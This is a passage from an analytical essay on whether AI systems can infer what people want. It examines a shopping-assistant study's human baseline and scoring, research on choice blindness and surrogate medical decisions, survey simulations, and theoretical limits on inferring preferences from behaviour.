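Low agreement is still a useful warning, but researchers should then find out who or what produced the reference answers. If they came from a vote, a panel of people is a fairer comparison than an individual. If they came from writers or from a labelling rule, researchers could retest people after showing them some of the labelled examples that models learn from. If people's scores on emotions rose from 46% to 75%, that would show that Jasper's advantage was mostly familiarity with the labels. If their scores stayed near 46%,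 the model would more plausibly have found something in the texts that readers miss.

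## What was measured when people identified 48% of intended tasks?

In the shopping study by Dai and colleagues, the reference answer was a product that the researchers picked before each session and hid from the assistant. A language model played a customer who wanted that product. The assistant, either a person or a model, talked to the customer and then ranked 15 products. Human assistants ranked the right one first in 48% of their sessions.

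The study measured a skill that Dai and colleagues call *task alignment*. It combines elicitation (getting missing information by asking) with intent inference (working out from the replies what the customer wants). The study stops there, without any purchase.

### The hidden product and the simulated customer

Dai and colleagues describe each session as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without seeing the whole situation. The assistant sees only the conversation, not the product or the customer's current idea of what they want. At each turn it sends a message and decides whether to stop.

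Researchers have used POMDPs for this purpose before. In *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), a robot had to work out which task a human teacher had in mind. It announced that it knew the task once it gave one a probability above 98%, and it was right in every trial. The language models in the shopping study had no such threshold. They were told to keep asking until they were confident, and they decided for themselves when they were.

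One of the hidden products was a toy excavator truck with an electric wheel, for children aged three and over. A language model wrote three opening requests for it, from most to least vague:

- The *abstract* request was "I need something to keep him busy".
- The *moderate* request asked for a fun toy that would hold his attention.
- The *concrete* request described a small child who is keen on construction vehicles and finds quiet toys boring.

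Even the concrete request doesn't mention excavators or electric wheels, so the assistant has to ask.

Two language-model prompts produce the customer's side of the conversation. The first plays the customer, who answers briefly, volunteers nothing, and relies only on a short statement of their current intent. The customer can say they aren't sure, but must not make up a brand, size or material that the statement doesn't include. The second, called the *intent evolver*, includes the hidden product. After each exchange, it rewrites the customer's intent, moving it closer to the product as far as the conversation justifies.

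Suppose the assistant asks whether the boy would like a toy that drives itself. The customer's intent mentions only construction vehicles, so the customer might say they aren't sure. The evolver can then add self-driving toys to the intent, because they have now come up in the conversation. The customer can mention them when the assistant next asks, so a good question can lead to a useful answer a turn later.

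To make the list of 15 products, the researchers had a language model guess the search term that led to the product and took the first 14 Amazon results for that term. After each turn, they showed the model the conversation and the list in a separate thread and asked for a ranking, so the model never saw the list during the conversation itself. People ranked the products after they had finished talking.

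The task is much harder because the assistant can't see the list. Four yes-or-no answers can distinguish 16 possibilities, so an assistant who could see the list would need at most four questions if the customer could answer anything. Without the list, the assistant doesn't know whether to ask about colour, size or batteries.

### Two ways to score the same ranking

The 48% is a measure called CommitAcc@1, the share of sessions in which the right product is first in the ranking when the conversation ends. It gives no credit for second place. The other main measure, CommitReward, gives partial credit for a high ranking and takes off a little for each turn:

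CommitReward = 1.5 × [1 − (rank − 1)/14] − 0.02 × turns

The part in square brackets is the *normalized rank*, which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. If an assistant ranks the toy truck third after six turns, the session is a failure under CommitAcc@1, but its CommitReward is 1.5 × 0.857 − 0.12, or 1.17. Ranking the truck first would have given 1.38. Each place in the ranking changes the reward by 0.107, about the same as the penalty for five turns.

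Which assistant scores better can therefore depend on the measure. Suppose two assistants each rank the products after two turns. An assistant that always ranks the right product third has an accuracy of 0% and a reward of 1.25. One that ranks it first half the time and last the other half has an accuracy of 50% and a reward of 0.71. The first would be more useful for suggesting a few products to a customer, and the second for buying one on the customer's behalf.

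### What the models scored

Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on shopping tasks, professional assignments from GDPval, and command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They had a language model write 14 altered versions of each professional and command-line task. For example, a request to draft a letter offering to buy a property became 14 similar requests with different clients, addresses and prices. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

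| Tasks | Abstract request | Moderate request | Concrete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| GDPval | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

On the professional and command-line tasks, models usually found the right task once the request was concrete. Those requests included details such as the file name and key numbers, which the model could match to one of the candidates. Concrete requests helped much less on the shopping tasks, where they described the customer's situation but often left out the details that distinguished one search result from another.

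When fully informed, the models were about equally good at shopping tasks. All 14 scored between 81% and 88% on the original benchmark, which asks for products that match a written search. They differed widely in the conversations, where their average normalized rank ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. Models that did well in one of the three settings tended to do well in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for general capability. Dai and colleagues conclude that task alignment is a separate ability. Part of that ability may be a habit of stopping early or late, since each model stopped after a similar number of turns in all three settings. GPT-5.4, for example, stopped within about two turns on average.

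### Fifty people and five products

For the human baseline, Dai and colleagues recruited 50 fluent English speakers in the US or UK through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each participant did one session for a fixed payment equivalent to about $12 an hour. They acted as the assistant for one of five products, starting from a concrete request, and could talk to the simulated customer for up to 15 turns.

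People were right in 48.0% of sessions (standard error 7.1 points), and the best model, GLM-5.1, was right in 36.9% (standard error 6.0 points). The standard error of the difference is √(7.1² + 6.0²), or 9.3 points, so the 11-point gap is about 1.2 standard errors. If people and GLM-5.1 were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time.

The evidence that people beat a typical model is stronger than the evidence that they beat GLM-5.1. The median model scored about 25% on the same products, more than two standard errors below the people's score. Because GLM-5.1 was the best of 14 models, luck may have raised its score, in which case the people's true lead over it would be larger.

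The paper's summary puts the 48% beside the models' averages of 22–32%. Those averages come from abstract requests and cover all three kinds of task, while people had concrete requests and did only shopping. The fair comparison is with the models' scores on the same five products:

| Product | People | Best model on that product |
|---|---|---|
| Antacid | 67% (8 of 12) | 38% |
| Wellies (rubber boots) | 50% (6 of 12) | 23% |
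| Travel mug | 18% (2 of 11) | 8% |
| Dog treats | 67% (6 of 9) | 100% |
| Toiletry bag | 33% (2 of 6) | 69% |

The counts in brackets follow from the published percentages and standard errors. Each model had about 13 sessions per product.

Thirteen of the 14 models never ranked the right travel mug first, and GPT-5.4-nano did so once. A search for travel mugs presumably returns many that differ mainly in brand, colour and size, and the customer was told not to make up such details. Models often came close. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reward of 1.09, for example, implies that it typically ranked the right mug about fourth or fifth.

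Seven models identified the dog treats every time. GPT-5.4's reward of 1.477 is so near the maximum that the model must have stopped after about one turn, so the opening request was probably enough to identify the product. Three of the nine people still got it wrong. They may have been careless, or they may have noticed something in the conversation that pointed to another product.

Dog treats, one of the five products, account for a large part of many models' scores. GPT-5.4 was right in 14 of its 65 sessions, and 13 of those 14 were for dog treats. On the other four products combined, people were right in 44% of sessions and the best model in about 23%. That is a bigger lead for people than the headline figures show, although it comes from dropping a product after seeing the results.

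Five products are too few to represent shopping in general. The standard errors cover only how much the scores might change with new sessions on the same products, and other products could change them far more. Qwen3.5-35B was the best model with concrete requests across the full set of shopping products, at 41.7%, but it scored 29.2% on the five products in the human study. With abstract requests on the full set, it scored 53.9%. That is higher than the people's 48%, but what people would have scored on the full set is unknown.

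The information ceiling, the best average score that the available information allows, is also unknown. The highest scores on each of the five products, from people or a model, average 61%. This is a rough guide to what an excellent assistant could achieve. It may be too high, because picking the best of 15 noisy scores favours lucky ones, or too low, because better questions might have got more information from the customer.

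### Why people came last on the other measure

People had the highest accuracy but the lowest CommitReward. Their average was 0.642, while the models ranged from 0.703 to 1.098. Partial credit could explain some of this, because people's wrong answers may have been further off than the models', but the human figure is still suspiciously low.

People had at most 15 turns, so the deduction for turns was at most 0.30. Their average normalized rank was therefore at most (0.642 + 0.30) / 1.5, or 0.628. The 48% who were right had a normalized rank of 1, which leaves an average of at most (0.628 − 0.48) / 0.52, or 0.28, for those who were wrong. That means they ranked the right product around 11th at best. A random order would put it between 8th and 9th on average when it wasn't first. Ranking all 15 products at random after one turn would give an expected reward of 0.73, which is higher than people's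 average of 0.642.

The figures for dog treats are even stranger, because the published average of 0.675 is below the lowest possible average. Six of the nine people were right, so each earned at least 1.5 − 0.30, or 1.20. If the other three ranked the right product last and used all 15 turns, each earned −0.30. The lowest possible average is therefore (6 × 1.20 − 3 × 0.30) / 9, or 0.70.

At least one of the published figures must therefore be wrong, or the researchers must have calculated people's rewards differently, perhaps with a different weight for the ranking. With a weight of 1 instead of 1.5, which is what they used when training a model, conversations of ten turns would imply that people who were wrong ranked the right product about fifth on average, a much more believable result. This is only a guess, because Dai and colleagues don't describe how people entered their rankings or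 report how many turns they took.

Until someone explains the discrepancy, people's last place on CommitReward shouldn't count as evidence that models were better. The 48% figure is less likely to be affected by this problem because it depends only on which product each person ranked first.

### Were people better at asking or at inferring?

People may have been more accurate because they asked better questions or because they made better use of the answers. To find out which, Dai and colleagues had the 14 models rank the products based on the people's conversations.

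| Who talked to the customer | Who ranked the products | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The same models | about 25% (median) |
| People | Models | 49.5% (median) |
| People | The same people | 48% |
| Models | People | not tested |

When given the people's conversations, the median model nearly doubled its accuracy, and eight of the 14 models beat the people who had held them. Dai and colleagues conclude that people's advantage was in communication, since models could infer the product about as well as people when someone else had asked the questions.

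The replay is good evidence that the people's conversations contained more useful information, but it doesn't show that models were better at inference. A difference of 1.5 points is less than one session in 50, and if people and models were equally good, about half the models would beat the people by luck.

The result also doesn't show that people asked better questions, because they may just have asked more. GPT-5.4 usually stopped within two turns, while people could have used all 15. To check, one could make the models ask as many questions as the people did and see how much of the gap remained. In another part of the study, GPT-5.4 talked to simulated customers for about ten turns on average and was right 37% of the time, compared with 22% on the five products in the human study. The products were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that stopping too soon was part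 of the problem.

The table's missing row, with people ranking products from the models' conversations, would also help. A score of only 25% would confirm that those conversations lacked the necessary information. A score of 40% would mean that people have an advantage in inference that the replay did not detect.

The button game described earlier also suggests that people are good at gathering information, since they chose buttons better than models set to reason at length. In the shopping study, Dai and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible. A model that can think before it replies might notice that it knows too little to stop, so the results may understate what these models could do with more reasoning.

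### How realistic was the customer?

The people in the human study were talking to a language model playing the customer, and a real customer might have been easier or harder to understand. To test this, Dai and colleagues recruited other people to play the customer, each with a product from their own Amazon purchase history, and paired them with three models. They then built a simulated customer for each of the same products and ran the models again.

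Real and simulated customers gave similar results on average. Models found the right product in 40.9% of sessions with real people and 42.0% with simulated customers, and the conversations lasted about 13 and 12 turns, respectively. Results for individual models differed more, but the differences partly cancel out in the averages. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time with real people and 37% with simulated customers. For Qwen3.5-9B, the published averages imply about 29% with real people and 42% with simulated customers. With about 25 people per model, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's reward was also higher with real people, at 1.15 compared with 0.98, a gap of more than two standard errors. The simulation seems roughly right on average, but it may favor some models over others.

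The models also behaved differently in this check. GPT-5.4 talked for 10 to 12 turns instead of its usual one or two, and Dai and colleagues don't explain why. The check therefore compares the simulated customer with real people in long conversations, while many scores in the main results come from short ones.

The real customers all knew which product they had in mind because they had already bought it, so their case is closest to the concrete request. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test vague customers this way, and that the simulation leaves out much of what real customers do, such as changing their minds, contradicting themselves or getting annoyed.

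The design of the simulated customer also affects the scores. When the researchers switched off the intent evolver, so that the customer's intent stayed the same throughout, the three models' rewards rose from about 1.0 to about 1.2. That increase is larger than the gap between the middle and top models in the five-product test. Dai and colleagues think the customer became too transparent without the evolver, and they accept that their absolute scores depend on this design.

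The 48% measures how well people understand a language model playing a customer, since no session paired a human assistant with a human customer. People might do better with human customers, because they could draw on shared experience of shopping for a toddler or a dog. They might also do worse, because real customers can be distracted and have no hidden prompt steering them towards the right product.

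### Knowing when the answer is uncertain

Being wrong half the time is less of a problem if the assistant knows when it is unsure. Dai and colleagues measured this for the five models that reported probabilities for their answers. After each turn, they labelled the 15 products with letters in a random order, asked the model which one the customer wanted, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are:

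H = −Σ p log p / log 15

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all probability to one product and 1 when it assigns equal probability to all 15. An even split between three products gives log 3 / log 15, or 0.41.

Dai and colleagues called a model confident if its entropy at the end of the session was below the median for all sessions, and uncertain if it was above. This gives four outcomes:

- *Confidently correct*: the model ranks the right product first and is confident.
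- *Lucky correct*: it ranks the right product first but is uncertain.
- *Confidently wrong*: it ranks another product first and is confident.
- *Honestly uncertain*: it ranks another product first but is uncertain.

With abstract shopping requests, GPT-5.4 was confidently wrong in 43% of sessions and expressed uncertainty in 44%. The larger Qwen3.5-397B was right about twice as often but was also confidently wrong in 43%.

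These labels use the median as the cut-off, so about half of all sessions count as confident even if every model is unsure most of the time. "Honestly" can also be misleading, because a model can spread its probabilities widely in the separate thread and still tell the customer that it has found the right product. Dai and colleagues don't report these outcomes for people, so we can't tell how many of the 26 people who chose wrongly knew they were guessing.

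The results are most informative about training. Dai and colleagues trained two versions of the small model Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations. One used supervised fine-tuning to learn to imitate 500 example conversations, each the best of five generated attempts. The other used reinforcement learning, practising with the simulated customer and receiving a higher reward when the right product ranked higher. They tested each version on about 300 sessions with abstract requests.

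| Result | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently correct | 11.0% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Lucky correct | 4.0% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| Confidently wrong | 53.0% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| Honestly uncertain | 32.0% | 49.5% | 57.5% |
| CommitAcc@1 | 15.2% | 19.6% | 23.6% |
| CommitReward | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Both versions were confident less often, which would reduce confident mistakes even if they had learned nothing else. But after reinforcement learning, the model was also more likely to be right when it was confident. It was right in 17% of its confident sessions before training (11.0 / 64.0) and 47% afterwards (16.9 / 35.7). That could be very useful, because an assistant could use its confidence to decide whether to go ahead or ask another question.

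The rise in CommitReward is less impressive than it looks. The formula implies that the model ranked the right product about 11th on average before training and about 8th after reinforcement learning, which is about what a random order would give. Yet the trained model ranked the right product first more than three times as often as chance would, so it must often have ranked it very low in the other sessions. This pattern would appear if unusable rankings were scored as last place, or if conversations led the model towards the wrong kind of product.

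Training also made little difference on the five products from the human study. Qwen3.5-9B scored 26.6% on them before training, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. These differences are too small to mean much, given standard errors of several points. All three scores are far below the 48% that people scored.

### Results since then

Training a model with simulated users can make it better at understanding real ones, at least on another task. The shopping experiment left this question open. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to train a model of similar size to ask about details missing from image requests. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely than the untrained one, and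 it asked fewer questions.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in the shopping study. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six of the same seven developers on questions about company accounts that were ambiguous, for example because "operating income" could refer to the whole company or one division. Two people with financial training answered 50 of these questions and got 30% right. Claude Sonnet 5 got 44% right on a 50-question sample, which makes it superhuman by this baseline.

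Claude Sonnet 5's lead doesn't show that it was better at asking, because people could ask only one yes-or-no question while models could ask several, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 46% when it couldn't ask any. The human score of 48% is also below the 50% expected from choosing at random between the two figures in the passage people saw, one for the intended reading and one for a more obvious reading. Wang and colleagues had removed questions for which a model found the intended reading in at least two of ten attempts without clarification, which left questions where the natural reading was usually wrong.

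## Is there a correct answer to what a person wants?

In the shopping study, the correct answer was whichever product the researchers had hidden. Outside an experiment, nobody fixes the answer in advance. An evaluator could define what a person wants as the task the test's designer chose, what the person says, what the person later chooses, or what the person would endorse after thinking it over.

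### Four standards

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant, "Find me a gym near my office." Her request is later used in a benchmark, and the designer sets the reference answer as the cheapest gym within ten minutes' walk. If someone had asked Ruth at the time, she would have said she wanted a pool. A week later she joins the gym her friend goes to, which has no pool. If she had looked through her bank statements first, she would have remembered that she hardly used her last two memberships and preferred a pay-per-visit pass.

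| What counts as correct | Ruth's case | What a superhuman score would show |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's task | Cheapest gym | The system recovers the designer's choice more often than the people tested |
| The person's own report | Gym with a pool | The system predicts what people say they want better than, for example, their friends do |
| The person's later choice | Friend's gym | The system predicts what people will do better than their friends do, or than they do themselves |
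| Endorsement on reflection | Pay-per-visit pass | The system knows people's considered aims better than they do when they ask |

An assistant that recommends the pass is right only by the last of the four standards. That is also the only standard that supports the claim that a system knows what people want better than they do. It is the hardest to score, because there is usually no record of what someone would have concluded after more thought.

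### Do people notice when they get the wrong thing?

If people always knew what they wanted, their reports, choices and considered opinions would rarely differ. One experiment suggests that people can lose track of a choice they made seconds earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

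People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they mentioned only afterwards are included. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

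But people may notice more than they say. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised replication in Singapore, participants remarked on 16.9% of swaps when they happened, but 75% of participants had reported some kind of problem by the end.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56% of the swaps during the experiment. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair. They identified 84% of them and wrongly picked only 3% of the others. The ten people who had said nothing during the experiment still identified an average of 6.7 of their eight swaps,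 and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened more after swaps, including those they didn't mention.

Some of the 84% may reflect hindsight, because people who know about the trick can work out which pictures they would never have chosen. The pictures also stayed on screen for five seconds, and no sleight of hand suggested that the wrong picture was theirs. Still, the original 13% is better read as the share of swaps people mentioned than as the share they noticed.

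The difference hardly matters to an evaluator who relies on people's reports. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. A shopping assistant that delivered the wrong product and asked "Is this what you wanted?" might likewise get a yes, at least when little depends on the choice, as in these experiments.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

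Medicine offers much more evidence on how well people know each other's wishes. When patients can't speak for themselves, doctors often ask a surrogate, usually a relative, what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would accept in hypothetical situations and having the surrogates predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, covers 16 such studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked themselves did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't help. In a later review of planning for dementia care, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, median agreement was 71%.

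The same researchers then compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule, from *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007), predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. On the scenarios the rule covered, which were probably easier than average, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%.

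A simpler rule, always giving the patients' most common answer, does even better in some cases. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of stroke treatment with the same main title as the review, compared the answers of 200 patients and their surrogates. The table shows the surrogates' accuracy beside the rule's.

| Would the patient want... | Surrogates | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
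| A clot-dissolving drug, rather than no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% (yes) |
| A procedure to remove the clot, rather than the drug? | 87% | 90.5% (no) |
| To join a standard randomised trial, rather than get the drug? | 74% | 78.5% (no) |

Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time across all four scenarios, but kappa, which corrects for chance, never exceeded 0.18. As with majority votes, a predictor can outscore people by ignoring the details of each case. An AI system that scored a few points higher than relatives might therefore be relying only on the fact that most people want the drug, without using any information about the patient.

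*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) raises a related objection to training a language model on a patient's digital records to predict their treatment choices. If the records contain evidence of what the patient wanted, doctors can read it directly. If they don't, the model will at best predict what similar people want, while sounding as if it knew the patient.

The patients' own answers also change. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked patients about their care more than once. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. Some had good reason to, since their answers often changed along with their health, mood or understanding of the prognosis. A surrogate who correctly remembers what a patient said a few months ago could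 therefore be wrong about what the patient wants now.

These figures count anyone who changed even once, so they make individual answers look less stable than they are. If each of four follow-up answers has an independent 15% chance of differing from the first, 48% of patients (1 − 0.85⁴) will change at least once. Murali and colleagues did find more change in studies that asked more often.

### Using a person's own consistency as the reference

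If people don't always repeat their own answers, it seems unfair to expect a model to match them every time. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how consistent people were in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered survey questions and played games for money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

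People gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. In 2024, the researchers divided the model's accuracy by people's consistency, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) quotes the result for simulations based on interviews as 85%. The revised paper uses the newer Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations, and its figures give these ratios:

| How the answer is predicted | Accuracy | Accuracy / 79.5% |
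|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Model given age, gender and other demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |

Giving everyone the same answers already produces a ratio of 0.75, so 0.92 is further from perfect than it sounds. The model with the interview and survey scores 13.5 points above that rule, about two-thirds of the 20.2 points between the rule and people's own consistency.

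The ratio of a system's accuracy to a person's retest consistency can also exceed 1. Suppose that whenever someone asks Ruth whether she would rather swim or lift weights, she has an 80% chance of saying "swim", depending on her mood. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A system that always predicts "swim" is right 80% of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. The system is superhuman compared with Ruth's retest, but it uses only her usual answer, which she presumably knows too. If the researchers had asked her to predict her answers instead of answering again, she could also have scored 80%.

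As with the emotion labels, the rate of agreement gives a rough ceiling on any predictor's accuracy. If a person's two answers are independent and the probability of each answer stays the same, average consistency of 79.5% puts the ceiling for the survey between 79.5% and about 89% (√0.795). The estimate will be wrong if people remembered their first answers or changed their minds between the two.

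Park and colleagues also checked whether the model's answers reflected the individual or just a typical person. With demographics alone, the model matched the person's real answers only 61% of the time, but it matched a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey, it matched the person 73% of the time and the simulation 64% of the time, so its answers reflected something about the individual.

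This partly answers Marchegiani's objection, at least for social attitudes. The interviews stated the answer to only about one scored question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A patient's records could also contain evidence like this, scattered in a form that a doctor would struggle to look up.

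The interview and survey didn't help the model predict what people did with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in the economic games was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between the two sessions. Success at predicting what people say about themselves is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict what they will choose.

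### When people haven't decided yet

Consistency is a useful reference only if people have an answer in the first place. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that people often turn to AI assistants before they have worked out their goals. Typing a request takes less effort than deciding what would help, and people often can't put what they want into words or don't know what the assistant could do.

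Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong. An assistant may finish the task before the person knows what they want, which leaves them to repair the result. Its first draft may limit what they consider afterwards. Or they may be satisfied with help that does them no good in the long run, for example when a burnt-out person asks for productivity tips, finds them useful and carries on exhausted. If asked to rate that conversation straight afterwards, the person would call it a success, but they might disagree on reflection.

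Clarifying questions aren't enough in such cases, because the person doesn't already have the answers. Jo and colleagues argue that assistants should slow people down and help them think. They base their argument on earlier research and illustrative conversations, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs. Their argument also depends on a debatable judgement about whose standard should count. In one of their examples, a student asks for solutions to a problem set but needs to understand the material. But the student may have thought it over and decided to just get the work done.

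Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turned the idea of unformed preferences into a shopping benchmark called CoShop. Each simulated user has a target item but starts out aware of only a few of the features that matter. For clothes, that means about four of 37 features on average. The agent can make the user aware of the others in three ways, depending on the feature:

- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
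- *Experience features* need examples, because the user knows what they like only when they see it.
- *Credence features*, such as the choice between two similar fabrics, need an explanation.

The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the features they have become aware of. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target item, so finding the target isn't enough if the user can't recognise it.

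None of the five models tested scored above 56% on clothes, films or books. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since replaced by newer models, scored 94.3% when it received the full preferences at the start and 27.6% after five turns of conversation. Saracay and colleagues attribute the failures to poor descriptions of the recommended items and to conversations that taught users too little.

To check that real shoppers resemble these users, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. But the researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and they may have gotten some answers only by asking twice.

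Saracay and colleagues argue that people construct preferences during a conversation, but the simulated users in CoShop can only discover preferences that match a target fixed beforehand. Similarly, the simulated shoppers in *AcCoRD* (2026) have preferences for niche options that they would be unlikely to think of themselves. Both are therefore still tests of a designer's task, though more realistic than a test in which users know everything from the start. If people do construct their preferences, two good assistants could lead Ruth to different gyms, and she might be happy with either.

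### Separating mistakes from aims

To succeed by any of the first three standards, a system only has to predict something: the designer's choice, Ruth's words or her actions. Under the fourth, it may have to serve Ruth better than she serves herself. There is a theoretical argument that no amount of watching her behaviour would be enough for that:

1. People make mistakes, so what they do doesn't always serve their aims.
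2. A system that copies people perfectly will copy their mistakes.
3. To do better than they do, it must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes.
4. Behaviour alone doesn't show which parts are mistakes.
5. So a system needs something besides behaviour to serve people better than they serve themselves.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues for the first three steps in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. It could predict that Ruth will join her friend's gym and stop going by March. It would still need to decide whether to sign her up, which depends on whether her mistake was joining or giving up. Christiano thinks that describing how people fall short of their goals is probably as hard as describing human behaviour in full. Models are usually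 improved by making their predictions more accurate, but this doesn't help separate good decisions from bad ones.

Step 4 comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

p(R) = π

Suppose Ruth stays at home every evening. Many combinations of wants and planners fit:

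| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To be fit | She gives too much weight to comfort tonight |
| To stay at home | She always picks what she wants most |
| Nothing in particular | She stays at home whatever she wants |
| To be at the gym | She always picks what she wants least |

Further observation can't settle the question, because we can fill in each row so that it predicts everything Ruth will ever do. Any reward function fits her behaviour if the planner ignores it, as in the third row.

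When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure complexity, K, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair (p, R) that fits Ruth's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The third row consists of almost nothing else. If p_π is the planner that ignores its reward and 0 is a reward function that is zero everywhere, then for every pair that fits:

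K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here c is a small constant. The second and fourth rows are about equally simple in their extreme forms, where Ruth wants exactly what she does or exactly the opposite. Most people would find the first row the most believable, but it needs more detail about how much Ruth overvalues comfort and when. Preferring simplicity could therefore favour the three implausible rows.

The proof of the inequality assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable description is more complex, because human biases are intricate and people have long looked for a simple theory of them. Step 4 doesn't depend on that conjecture, since reversing both the wants and the planner in any pair that fits the behaviour gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple. So neither behaviour nor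 simplicity can show whether Ruth wants to be fit or unfit.

### Assumptions, questions and their limits

Nobody who knows Ruth would seriously consider that she wants to be unfit and fails at it every time she exercises. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, so the result leaves open that a system could infer what people want if somebody builds them in.

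A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but with random slips:

P(option) ∝ exp(value of option)

If Ruth stays at home on nine evenings in ten, this model implies that she values staying at home 2.2 units (log 9) more than going to the gym. That conclusion is reasonable if she misses the gym at random, but wrong if her willpower fails in the same way every evening. A better model might treat regret as a sign of a mistake, although people can also regret good decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system with the wrong assumptions may act on them very confidently.

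For many practical tasks, simple assumptions are good enough. Christiano accepts that goal inference can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and their errors are easy to describe, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. Finding a gym with a pool is much closer to the driving case, so the impossibility result is no reason to think shopping assistants can't work.

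A system could also ask Ruth whether she wants to be fit. In the formal argument, her answer is one more piece of behaviour, and it is also consistent with a planner that always makes her say the opposite of what she wants. Asking therefore assumes that people's answers are usually sincere and informed. This assumption is much easier to accept than a full theory of human error, but it is weakest where people haven't formed a preference, or where they would go along with whatever the assistant gave them.

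People can also change their judgements about their own rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. An assistant that explains the options before asking may get a better-informed answer, but how it explains them could also influence that answer. A reader commenting on Christiano's essay suggests keeping people's options open when their preferences are unclear, even if that means giving something up. For Ruth, that would favour the pay-per-visit pass.

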